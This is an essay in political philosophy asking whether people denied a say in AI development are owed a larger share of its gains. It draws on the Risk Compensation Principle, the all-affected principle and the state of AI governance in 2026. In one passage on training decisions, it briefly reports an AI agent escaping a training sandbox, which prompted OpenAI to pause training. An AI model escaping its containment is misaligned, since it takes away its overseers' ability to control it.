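# Are People Denied a Say in AI Development Owed a Larger Share of Its Gains?

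## Sharing AI gains as compensation for risk

Compensation for AI risk is the proposal that people endangered by AI development should receive part of the wealth it creates. Dennis, Manning and colleagues note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Some researchers think later systems could cause a catastrophe, or even end human life. Such a disaster would affect people in every country, most of whom had no part in building the systems. If development goes well, the gains could be very large, and the shareholders of a few firms might collect most of them.

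Some philosophers conclude that everyone who carries the risk has a claim on the gains. But only some of these people have a say in AI development, meaning a real opportunity, used or not, to influence decisions before they are made. Do those without a say have a claim to a larger share than people who ran the same risk and had one?

### The Risk Compensation Principle

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue explicitly for compensation in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a book chapter about what good policy would look like if machine superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities, were on its way. They give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds a superintelligent machine that might kill everyone, she shares the risk. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also receive a commensurate share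 of the benefits if things turn out well.

They generalize from her case to the Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by others' activities, and the compensation should cover the probable harm. The principle is strongest when nobody could, or would, pay in full after the harm, for instance because the victim is dead or the culprit has too little money or insurance. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

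Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift policy for people with many different values, so their conclusion applies only to actors who already give fairness some weight. They also warn in a footnote that a clumsy version of the principle could discourage useful experiments. A laboratory that had to pay for every risk it created, but could collect nothing for the cures it made possible, would do too little research.

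Bostrom and colleagues base the girl's claim on her exposure to risk, which all humans would share "whether or not they participate in or consent to the project". They do not treat lack of consent as a reason for compensation, and an AI engineer who helped build the machine would also qualify for a share. They discuss consent and political participation some pages later, under the heading of process. One worry there is that a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk people into almost any deal, which would make their consent worth little. They do not ask whether people left out of the process should receive more of the proceeds, and the chapter's arguments are compatible with either answer.

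The girl's case does not help much in answering this question, because she differs from a well-informed voter in California in several ways at once. She is a child, she is not a citizen of a country that builds frontier AI, and she knows nothing about the technology. If she seems to deserve more than the voter, it is hard to tell which of these facts is the reason.

### What exposure is, and whether it harms anyone

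Exposure means facing a higher chance of harm because of someone else's activity. A pure risk is an imposed risk that never turned into harm. The base share is what a person should receive for exposure alone, before any addition for lacking a say.

One possible justification for the base share is that exposing people to danger harms them, but philosophers disagree about whether it does. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, argues that a pure risk does not in itself make a person's life go worse. It can have harmful effects, such as anxiety, but only in a narrow range of cases. The Azerbaijani girl falls outside that range, since she cannot be anxious about something she has never heard of. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues instead that intentionally imposing a risk on people who have not consented can both wrong and harm them. It is debatable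 whether AI development imposes risk intentionally in this sense, since developers may know about the risk without aiming at it.

The Risk Compensation Principle does not depend on either of them being right. It appeals to fairness in sharing burdens and benefits, and fairness can require sharing a burden even if it did not harm the person who bore it. Still, the claim to a base share is less secure than a claim to compensation for a broken leg.

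### Payment for risk, payment for harm, and generosity

Suppose a person faces a 1% chance of a loss valued at 1,000 units. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. Payment for risk gives this person 10 units whatever happens. Payment for harm gives 1,000 units, but only if the loss occurs. Ferretti's *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation* names these as the two options people usually consider. Both cost the payer the same on average, but only payment for risk gives money to people who were exposed to the risk and not harmed.

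Negligence law generally compensates people for harm rather than risk, so a person whom someone has carelessly endangered but not injured cannot sue. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) describe this rule as one of the most fundamental tenets of negligence law and challenge it. The legal scholar Glen Robinson had earlier argued that courts should award damages equal to the value of the risk, at least in cases of exposure to toxic substances. Robinson drew on cases in which a doctor's treatment deprives a patient of the chance of recovery. Courts compensate patients for that lost chance, and Robinson argued that they should likewise compensate people for an added risk of harm.

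Vincent replies in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk* that the two are not mirror images. In Vincent's example, a prisoner is in a room with four doors, three of them open. One open door leads to safety, and hungry lions wait behind the other three doors. Locking the safe door makes a bad end certain, while unlocking the fourth door only makes it more likely. Vincent disputes only whether existing legal principles already support Robinson's scheme. The Risk Compensation Principle is advice to policymakers and gives no one a right to sue, so the objection is weaker against it than against Robinson's scheme.

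Robinson's scheme is hard to apply to AI because of when it awards damages. As Vincent reports it, Robinson would award them only while the danger is still live, and not once everyone knows that the harm will not come. The girl, however, collects her share of AI's gains only if things turn out well, after the risk has proved to be a pure one. Developers could address this by committing to the payment now. She would then hold a claim on the good outcome throughout the dangerous period, much as a shareholder does, and collect later. The promised payment has to be slightly larger than her expected loss, because she can collect only in the 99% of cases where no disaster happens. To be worth 10 units in advance, it has to be 10 ÷ 0.99, or about 10.1. At a 10% risk, the expected loss would be 100 and the promised payment about 111.

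There is also a moral case for paying those who actually suffer harm. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, examines theories on which a practice is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject the principles behind it. One version judges those principles by people's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Endörfer objects that this version is callous because it cannot explain why victims should prefer compensation for their harm to compensation for their risk. In the example, the person who received 10 units and then lost 1,000 would seem to be owed nothing more under this version. That is a good reason to pay for harm wherever someone is left to pay and someone to receive, as there would be after a limited AI disaster. It does not apply to extinction, where people can only be paid for the risk.

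Generosity is a reason to share the gains from AI that is separate from compensation. Bostrom and colleagues recommend it under the name "epsilon-magnanimity". Once the world is rich enough, they argue, a tiny fraction of its resources could satisfy a great many values, so it matters above all that the fraction not be zero. They estimate that giving every person $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times larger than that of 2017. Someone born long after the danger had passed could benefit from such a scheme despite never having been exposed to it. A rich person who had been exposed would have little need of the scheme, but would still have a claim to compensation. A wrong or a loss can increase what someone is owed, but nobody can demand a larger gift on the ground that the giver failed to consult them.

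### Where the money could come from

One possible source of compensation is the Windfall Clause, a voluntary but binding pledge that O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever reached an unprecedented level, such as 1% of world output. In their example, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would give away about $488 billion, or some $49 for each of ten billion people. They defend the pledge mainly as a response to lost jobs, concentrated wealth and a turbulent transition. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) instead proposes wide international shareholding in AI companies, though people with no savings to invest would gain little from it directly.

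Payment for risk is also absent from the usual reasons for sharing AI's benefits between countries. Dennis and colleagues sort those reasons into three groups: economic and social benefits, technological self-determination, and geopolitical advantage. Self-determination is the closest to having a say, since part of the complaint is that most countries depend on foreign systems whose development they can hardly influence. But the proposed remedy is computing power, training and infrastructure to give those countries influence in future, rather than payment for the influence they lacked.

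### Four people with the same risk

Holding everything else fixed helps isolate the effect of having a say. Four people each face the 1% chance of losing 1,000 units.

| Person | Situation | Vote in a competitive election? | Home country builds frontier AI? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adult voter in a developer country | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| B | Adult voter in a democracy that builds no frontier AI | Yes | No | 10 |
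| C | Adult in a developer country without competitive elections | No | Yes | 10 |
| D | Nine-year-old in A's country | No | Yes | 10 |

If shares are based on expected loss, each of the four has a base share of 10. Many people would want more than their expected loss before agreeing to a risk, but that would raise all four shares equally. Do B, C and D have a claim to a larger share than A?

The example assumes that the four people are alike in their exposure to risk, their other benefits from AI, and their governments' responsibility for the risk. In practice, exposures differ, and a larger exposure is a reason for a larger base share. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, describes a society in which everyone has agreed to nuclear power but only some people live next to the plant. The neighbours can fairly receive extra money, although they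 had the same say as everyone else. A might also profit from AI in ways that B does not, through wages or public services, and A's government might share responsibility for the risk. Either fact could justify a gap between A's and B's shares that had nothing to do with who had a say.

It also overstates A's influence. One vote among many millions, for candidates who may never mention AI, gives A little chance to influence anything. If A has almost no say, the gap between A and the others is smaller.

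### The argument for a larger share

None of the works discussed so far argues that B, C and D should receive more. The case for giving them more has to be pieced together in six steps.

1. Exposure to a serious risk from other people's activities grounds a claim to compensation.
2. The people affected were entitled to a say in the decision to run the risk, as the all-affected principle in democratic theory holds.
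3. Some of them had no say.
4. Lacking a say wronged these people, or cost them something, over and above the exposure.
5. Money is a fitting remedy for that wrong or cost.
6. It is possible to work out, at least roughly, how large the addition should be.

Step 1 gives each of the four 10 units and provides no reason to treat them differently. The difference has to come from steps 2 to 4, and step 4 is probably the hardest to establish. A critic can accept that B should have had a say and did not, but still argue that B's only complaint is about the danger, for which B is already compensated by the 10 units.

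Step 5 depends on the conclusion of step 4. If being denied a say causes people a loss, such as losing the chance to bargain for better terms, money gives them back the kind of thing they lost. If it wrongs them, money is a less suitable remedy. Hayenhjelm gives the example of a stolen bicycle, where a new bicycle makes up for the loss but not for the theft. In her view, a payment can put a wrong right only if it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the act. A developer that paid B, C and D every year but kept making the same decisions without them would not meet that condition.

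Someone who agrees with negligence law that a pure risk warrants no payment could also reject step 1 and still accept steps 2 to 6. Those steps require that B, C and D were exposed, because exposure is what makes them affected, but they do not require that exposure itself earns anyone a payment. On this view, A receives nothing, and B, C and D receive only the addition.

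## What counts as a say in AI development, and who has one

The argument for a larger share needs a way to tell who had a say in AI development and who did not. The phrase "democratising AI" does not help much, because people use it to mean at least four things. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. Only influence over decisions counts as a say, so someone in Lagos who uses a chatbot every day but has no influence over what its developer trains next does not have one.

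### Grades of say

A person can have more or less influence over a decision. Five grades are enough for this question, from the strongest to the weakest:

1. Veto: the person can stop the activity by refusing, as a patient can refuse an operation.
2. Vote: the person casts one of the votes that settle the matter, as in a referendum.
3. Elected representation: the person helps choose the people who decide, or people with the power to overrule them.
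4. Consultation: the decision-maker asks for the person's views but is free to ignore them.
5. Consideration: someone else weighs the person's interests without asking.

Consideration falls short of a say because it gives the person no chance to influence anything. An engineer at an AI company might care a great deal about the girl in Azerbaijan, and might even make the choice she would have made, but the girl would still have had no part in it. Consideration is on the list because it is the most that some people get.

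These grades describe a person's formal say, which is the role the rules give them. Their effective say is their actual influence, roughly measured by the chance that changing their choice would change the outcome. Suppose each of the other members of a committee is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. On a committee of three, a member's vote is decisive when the other two split, which happens half the time. On a committee of 101, the other hundred split evenly only about 8% of the time, although each member has the same formal say as a member of the smaller committee. Someone with a veto is decisive whenever everyone else wants to go ahead.

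People can also have influence without any formal role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Job candidates seem to have more effect on a company's safety policy than most voters do, even though they have no formal role in setting it.

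A say is an opportunity, so a citizen who stays home on election day still has one, as does a citizen who votes and loses. The loser may object to the result but cannot claim to have been excluded. Two cases are harder. Members of a permanent minority can vote every time but know in advance that they will lose, so they have an equal formal say but almost no effective say. If Azerbaijan held a referendum on AI without telling anyone what the technology was, its voters would have a formal say but no real opportunity to use it.

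### Four decisions

At least four decisions affect how much risk people face. A company decides whether to start a training run, the long and expensive process that produces a new model. Someone decides whether to release the finished model, and to whom. Another decision is how fast to develop AI, because slower progress leaves more time to find and fix problems. Finally, someone sets safety limits, which determine what developers must demonstrate before they go further and how capable a system may become.

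A say only over a model's release comes late, because the model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI described the pause as damaging to its competitive position. People with a say only over the release of those models would have had no influence over the risk of such an escape.

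### Who decides in late 2026

Companies still decide when to train. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's security and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei adds that no incident prompted it. OpenAI's pause in September was also its own choice. Both decisions may have made people safer, but they gave people outside the companies consideration rather than a say, because each company could resume training on its own authority.

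The US government has more control over release. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which companies and agencies could use their most powerful models. In July 2026 two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, describes the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

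That shift should help American voters, who can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But they have trouble judging how the president uses the power. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and did not publish it. The text was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, a government that builds no frontier AI could not test the systems that put its citizens at risk. The independence of the American testers is also in doubt, because their centre belongs to the Commerce Department but its staff now report informally to a White House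 office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The companies mostly supervise themselves on safety limits. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

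Company leaders have themselves asked for more outside control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

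Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower gains in capability, and part of his plan was for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf's question applies even if Amodei is sincere and right about the pace, because people outside the company would then benefit from a good decision that they had no part in making.

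Legislation could give voters a say in AI development, but Congress has not yet passed any of the main proposals. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalizing what the administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast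 capabilities grow.

Any of these laws would strengthen American voters' representation in decisions about release, and the SAFE AI Act would also give them representation in decisions about the pace of development. None would give people in other countries a vote. Stronger American regulation could therefore make everyone safer while widening the gap between how much say Americans have and how much everyone else has.

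### Who is left out

The United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, have started talks on AI that include no other countries. Amodei mentions an incident-reporting hotline that the White House agreed on with China in September 2026. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

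In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a global dialogue in which all member states can discuss how to govern it. The panel's reports are not meant to prescribe policy, and the dialogue cannot bind a company or a government. On the scale above, this is consultation, and the people who make the most important decisions about AI can ignore it.

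The global dialogue is still an improvement on what came before. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. The global dialogue gives those 118 somewhere to speak. But participation was always a poor measure of who has a say over exposure to risk, because none of the seven initiatives gave its members authority over training runs, so Canada, which took part in all seven, has no more power than Chad to stop one in California.

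Many people also have no real vote in their own country. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Sweden that rates political systems, estimated in its 2025 *Democracy Report* that 72% of the world's population, about 5.8 billion people, lived under autocracy at the end of 2024. Adding this figure to the number of people in countries without frontier AI would count many people twice, so it is easier to count those who are excluded in neither way. The United States had roughly 245 million eligible voters in 2024, about 3% of humanity. If it is the only country that both holds competitive elections and has authority over the leading developers, about 97% of people have less of a say than an American voter. This figure is rough because a few other democracies have important AI laboratories and might have some influence over them.

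### What public-input exercises have let people decide

AI companies have also invited members of the public to take part in some of their decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework, Democracy Levels, for measuring how much power such exercises transfer. The measure is how much of a decision a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can decide without meaningful checks, has handed to a democratic process.

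| Level | Role of the democratic process |
|---|---|
| L0 | None. The authority decides alone. |
| L1 | It informs the authority, which chooses the topic and interprets the results. |
| L2 | It produces a full decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| L3 | Its decision is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed topic. |
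| L4 | Binding processes start automatically when certain conditions are met. |
| L5 | It also controls when and how democratic processes take place. |

Collective Constitutional AI, from 2023, is one of the best-known exercises. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on them. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some principles and used the results to train a research model. It later used one of the principles in training a released model. Ovadya and colleagues place the exercise at roughly L1. To reach L2, Anthropic would have had to set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles. A binding promise to adopt them would have made it L3.

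Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at L1, because they inform the company's policies and products without binding it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content moderation, is at L4 when it rules on individual posts but at L1 when it gives general policy advice. The levels measure how much control over a decision a company has given up, so a company can reach a high level on a decision that matters little to most people, such as a ruling on one post. The Board's members are also not representative of the public. Ovadya and colleagues assess representativeness separately from the levels, along with whether participants are informed and whether the company can legally bind itself.

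The exercises that Ovadya and colleagues grade put questions to the public about how a model should behave, which posts to remove, and similar matters, but none covered a training run or the pace of development. Yet Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision places large burdens on third parties who cannot easily opt out. They give the safety standards for releasing more capable models as an example. Catastrophic risk seems to be a clear case of such a burden, though whether everyone exposed to it ought to have a say is a separate question.

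Random selection also complicates the idea of a say. With about 260 million adults in the United States, each had roughly a 1 in 260,000 chance of a place among Anthropic's 1,000 participants. If everyone has the same chance, people who are not selected can at least say the process treated them as equals. Adults outside the United States had no chance. A global assembly chosen by lot would include them in the draw, but even at L3 it would give each person only a very small chance of a real vote.

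### Where the four people stand

A, the adult voter in a developer country, has elected representatives. If A is American, A can vote for members of Congress who support one of the three bills and for a president who would use the existing controls differently. This influence is real but slow. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, while Anthropic's delay, which Amodei calls very substantial in this race, lasts at least six weeks. They also mention a poll in which voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but the next presidential election is in 2028, and companies will probably have trained many more models by then.

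B elects a government too, but that government has no authority over the training runs. It can speak in the UN dialogue, and it may be able to set conditions for selling AI in its own market. Market rules give a citizen of a large economy such as the European Union more influence than most people in B's position, but they do not stop a company from training a model it never sells there. At best, an elected representative of B is among the people consulted about the training run.

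C's government may have at least as much power over AI companies as A's, but C cannot vote it out. Officials may consult C on a draft law, or simply decide what they think is good for people like C. It is hard to rank B and C against each other, because B can choose a government that has little power over the risk, while C has no control over a government that has a lot of power over it.

D, the nine-year-old, receives only consideration. D's parents may vote with D in mind, and officials may think about children when they write the rules. D will be able to vote in about 2035, but that vote won't affect the models companies train in 2027.

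A has the most say on this ranking, which supports paying B, C and D more, but A still has little. No American voter could have stopped Anthropic from starting its next training run in November, or can stop it from starting in January. Nobody asked A about either date, and A's representatives have not passed a law that would let them decide. A's formal say over a private company's training run is close to that of B, C and D, and A's effective say is smaller than that of an engineer choosing between two job offers.

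If having a say means having substantial, effective influence over the decisions that create the risk, almost no one has one. The exceptions are some executives, directors and senior officials, and perhaps some employees and investors. If any say at all counts, A has one, and B may too, through a government that other countries can ignore. No obvious threshold separates A from B, C and D. A has a little more say than they do. How much more depends on the decision, and the gap could grow if Congress passes one of the bills.

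## The principle that all affected should have a say

B had no say over the training run, but this is a grievance only if B was entitled to a say. The usual basis for this entitlement is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024) introduce it in *The All-Affected Principle* with the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. The American government is too dysfunctional to regulate the project. Even a well-run government might approve it, because Americans could come out ahead and the foreigners who face the storms can't vote in American elections. Under the all-affected principle, they and everyone else in the world should have a say.

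A frontier training run resembles the billionaire's project because a private actor in one country makes the decision and people everywhere bear some of the risk.

### From Justinian to Dahl

The emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code contains a maxim that Fung and Gray translate as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Taken literally, it would give each person a veto. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the less demanding modern principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government.

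Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion than this one, but he saw problems with it. School and zoning decisions affect different people in the same city, so each kind of decision might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in American elections because the results affected them profoundly. Goodin, in a chapter of Bowman's collection *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), describes Dahl's unease as typical. Proposals to let foreigners vote usually meet with disbelief, however good the argument for them.

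Dahl's principle is one answer to what democratic theorists call the boundary problem. Before a group can vote on anything, it has to be clear who belongs to it. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that the group cannot settle this by voting, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, lists three main answers: the people a decision affects, the people subjected to it, and people who share a nationality or culture. The first two have the most support.

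### What the principle leaves open

Versions of the principle differ in which interests count. Lagerspetz counts only harms, and would exclude trivial ones and "nosy" preferences, such as a believer's distress at the neighbours' private lives. Warren's *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) requires a significant effect on a person's life. This choice matters a great deal for zoning but very little for AI risk, since a global catastrophe would damage almost everything anyone has an interest in.

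Accounts of the principle also differ on what kind of influence people should have. Besides voting, Fung and Gray count speaking in a public council, joining a protest march and writing an opinion piece. They also count a passive form of influence, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people. Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that a benevolent monarch could consider people's interests and listen to their pleas while leaving them no power. Stilz therefore limits the principle to votes and other direct influence.

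If a chance to speak is enough, B may already have had one through the UN dialogue, and so would have no complaint. If people are entitled to a vote on the training run, A had no vote either. The case for larger shares is strongest if the entitlement is in between, such as the power to elect people who could stop the run.

Influence can also be equal, or proportional to what each person has at stake. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) favour proportional votes. Either rule would give our four people equal weight, because they face the same risk.

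Dahl applied the principle only to governments, so on his version nobody outside an AI company is entitled to a say when the company decides on its own to start a training run. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume also apply the principle to companies, philanthropies and other organisations. This broader version seems right for dangerous activities, because otherwise a government could remove everyone's entitlement to a say by leaving the decision to private actors, as the government does in Stephenson's Texas.

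### Actually or possibly affected

Goodin argued in 2007 that "affected" cannot mean "actually affected". Suppose a council holds a vote to choose between two landfill sites, one of which would affect only Ann and the other only Ben. If only people actually affected may vote, the choice of site determines whether Ann or Ben was entitled to vote, so the council cannot draw up the list of voters until it knows the result. Lagerspetz, who sets out the argument with a similar example, agrees that both people should take part whichever option wins.

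The same problem arises with a training run. If the company starts the run, it exposes all four people to a 1% risk. If it decides to wait, it does not expose them, and they were never entitled to a say in that decision.

The result is even stranger if only actual harm counts as an effect. In the 99% of cases where no disaster follows, nobody was entitled to a say. If the disaster is extinction, these are also the only cases in which anyone is left to collect a share of the gains. This version of the principle therefore cannot support a claim to a larger share.

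Goodin concludes that the principle should cover everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. Any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to another, so everyone in the world has a potential interest in every decision. Goodin accepts that almost everyone alive would ideally have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. He admits that this is impractical and looks for feasible approximations. He also suggests compensation as a possible substitute for a vote.

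Lagerspetz objects that this version cannot draw boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted the principle for. Goodin's ideal has no boundaries, and it provides no basis for choosing which ones would be second best. If humanity as a whole can't make a decision, it doesn't follow that a national electorate should make it rather than a local one.

Step 2 requires only that B, C and D were entitled to a say in one decision, not that anyone draw permanent boundaries. On Goodin's version of the principle, they were entitled to that say. But on the same version, both A and B were also entitled to a say over school timetables in Norway. If people are entitled to a say in nearly everything, they constantly go without one. The argument therefore needs a further reason, presumably the size of the stakes, why lacking a say over AI should entitle anyone to money.

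### A version for small risks of large harms

Angell and Huseby mention an option between actually and possibly affected, which is probably affected. In Lagerspetz's own similar formulation, competent adults should have an equal right to participate if and only if a decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. If "likely" describes the chance of harm, this version excludes all four people, because a 1% chance of disaster does not make disaster likely. It would also exclude the residents of a town from a decision to build a reactor with a 1% chance of meltdown, which is hard to accept.

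A better test for risk would combine the chance of a harm with its size, as the base share does. On this test, which can be called the exposure version, people should have a say in a decision if at least one option under serious consideration would expose them to a significant expected loss. This version avoids Goodin's circle because people can estimate the risks of the options before anyone chooses between them. It also avoids most of his expansion, since few decisions put the whole world in serious danger.

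Goodin could reply that whoever sets the agenda would then control who has a say. That is a fair objection on behalf of people who would gain from an option nobody proposed. It has less force here, because the risk to the four people comes from the option the company wants to pursue. The exposure version also needs a threshold for what counts as significant, and any exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary.

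The table shows who would have been entitled to a say over the training run under each version. Every row except the last assumes that the principle applies to companies.

| Version of the principle | Who was entitled to a say? |
|---|---|
| Actually harmed | All four if disaster follows, otherwise nobody |
| Actually exposed to risk | All four if the company starts the run, nobody if it waits |
| Likely to suffer harm | Nobody |
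| Possibly affected | All four, and in nearly every other decision too |
| Significantly exposed under a live option | All four |
| Significantly exposed, competent adults only | A, B and C |
| Affected by a government's decision | Nobody, unless a government makes the decision |

None of these versions gives B or C a stronger entitlement to a say than A has. But elections partly meet A's entitlement, while B and C have less influence or none. The principle excludes D only if it is limited to competent adults, and even then someone could represent D's interests.

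### The all-subjected principle

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in it. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should be allowed into the legislature. Many people find this principle more realistic because it seems to give the vote to roughly the people who already have it.

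It fits AI risk badly. A company that starts a training run gives orders to its employees, but it puts B in danger without commanding B to do anything.

The principle applies more readily if a legislature passes a law about training runs, but then it is unclear who is subject to the law. Goodin and Arrhenius discuss this problem in a working paper in Bowman's collection. On a narrow reading, a law binds only people who do what it regulates. Polluters would then be entitled to vote on pollution laws, but people who drink the polluted water would not. By the same reasoning, only AI developers would be entitled to vote on a law about AI safety.

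On a broader reading, a law binds everyone in the country, because anyone there might one day take up the regulated activity. This would give A a vote on the AI law, but for the wrong reason, since A's interest in the law has nothing to do with the remote chance that A will train a frontier model. B, who lives elsewhere, would still have no vote.

In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) also consider a threshold, giving people a vote if they are subject to enough of a country's laws. Counting laws does not work, since a legislature can put the same rules into one statute or ten. The laws' importance to the person's life seems to matter instead, and that depends on how the laws affect them. A government can also make some of its most serious decisions, such as going to war or closing a border, without passing a law, and people should have democratic control over those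 too. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that it might be best to treat the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, with being bound by a law as one important way of being affected.

This is a good argument against relying on subjection alone, though a defender might reply that B has a right not to be endangered, which courts or treaties should protect, but no right to help make another country's laws. C's position is different, because C's government binds C with its laws and gives C no real vote. If that government also decides whether training runs go ahead, the all-subjected principle supports C's claim to a say in its AI laws, but not B's.

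### Suitors and university applicants

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who all propose to the same woman. Her decision will greatly affect their lives, but it would be absurd for the five of them to vote on whom she marries. Stilz points out that giving the men smaller votes than hers would not help, because they should have no vote at all.

Stilz thinks the lesson extends to organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. They outnumbered the university's students and faculty, so they could have voted themselves in if they had had a vote on admissions. Similarly, the Navajo Nation's choice of which language to use in its elementary schools affects textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere, but the choice belongs to the Navajo. In Stilz's view, an account of individual and collective rights settles who should decide in these cases, and the all-affected principle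 adds little.

The rights Stilz has in mind are limited by justice. Harvard may not reject applicants because of their race, and a self-governing people may not significantly harm outsiders or threaten their essential rights. An AI company might say that its research is likewise its own business, but a decision to expose the whole world to a 1% chance of catastrophe is hard to fit within such limits. Nozick's case still shows that the principle needs an exception for choices within the decider's own rights, and the exception probably covers training runs with negligible risk.

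In *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, Carens (2024) agrees with Nozick that the men should have no say in whom the woman marries, but thinks the example hides how little freedom she had. When Nozick published it in the 1970s, she could not have married another woman, and staying single carried heavy burdens. Looking only at who makes a choice can distract from what the options are. Carens also argues that some options are wrong no matter who votes for them. For example, a state should not deny temporary workers certain rights even if the workers would agree to it, because desperate people will agree to almost anything.

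Carens's point is a bigger problem for step 2 than Nozick's. If it is simply wrong to impose a 1% risk of global catastrophe, a worldwide vote in favour would not make it right, and B's complaint is about the risk, not the lack of a say. If the risk is tiny, the company may be free to decide alone, in which case B was not entitled to a say. The principle therefore matters most for risks between these extremes, those too serious for a company to impose alone but potentially acceptable if the people exposed had a say. Some frontier training runs may well be in this range, given how large the benefits of AI could be, but it is not obvious which.

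### Why being affected should matter

Defenders of the principle often appeal to self-determination. People have an interest in directing their own lives, and other people's decisions can threaten that interest. Letting people vote on those decisions is supposed to give them back some control.

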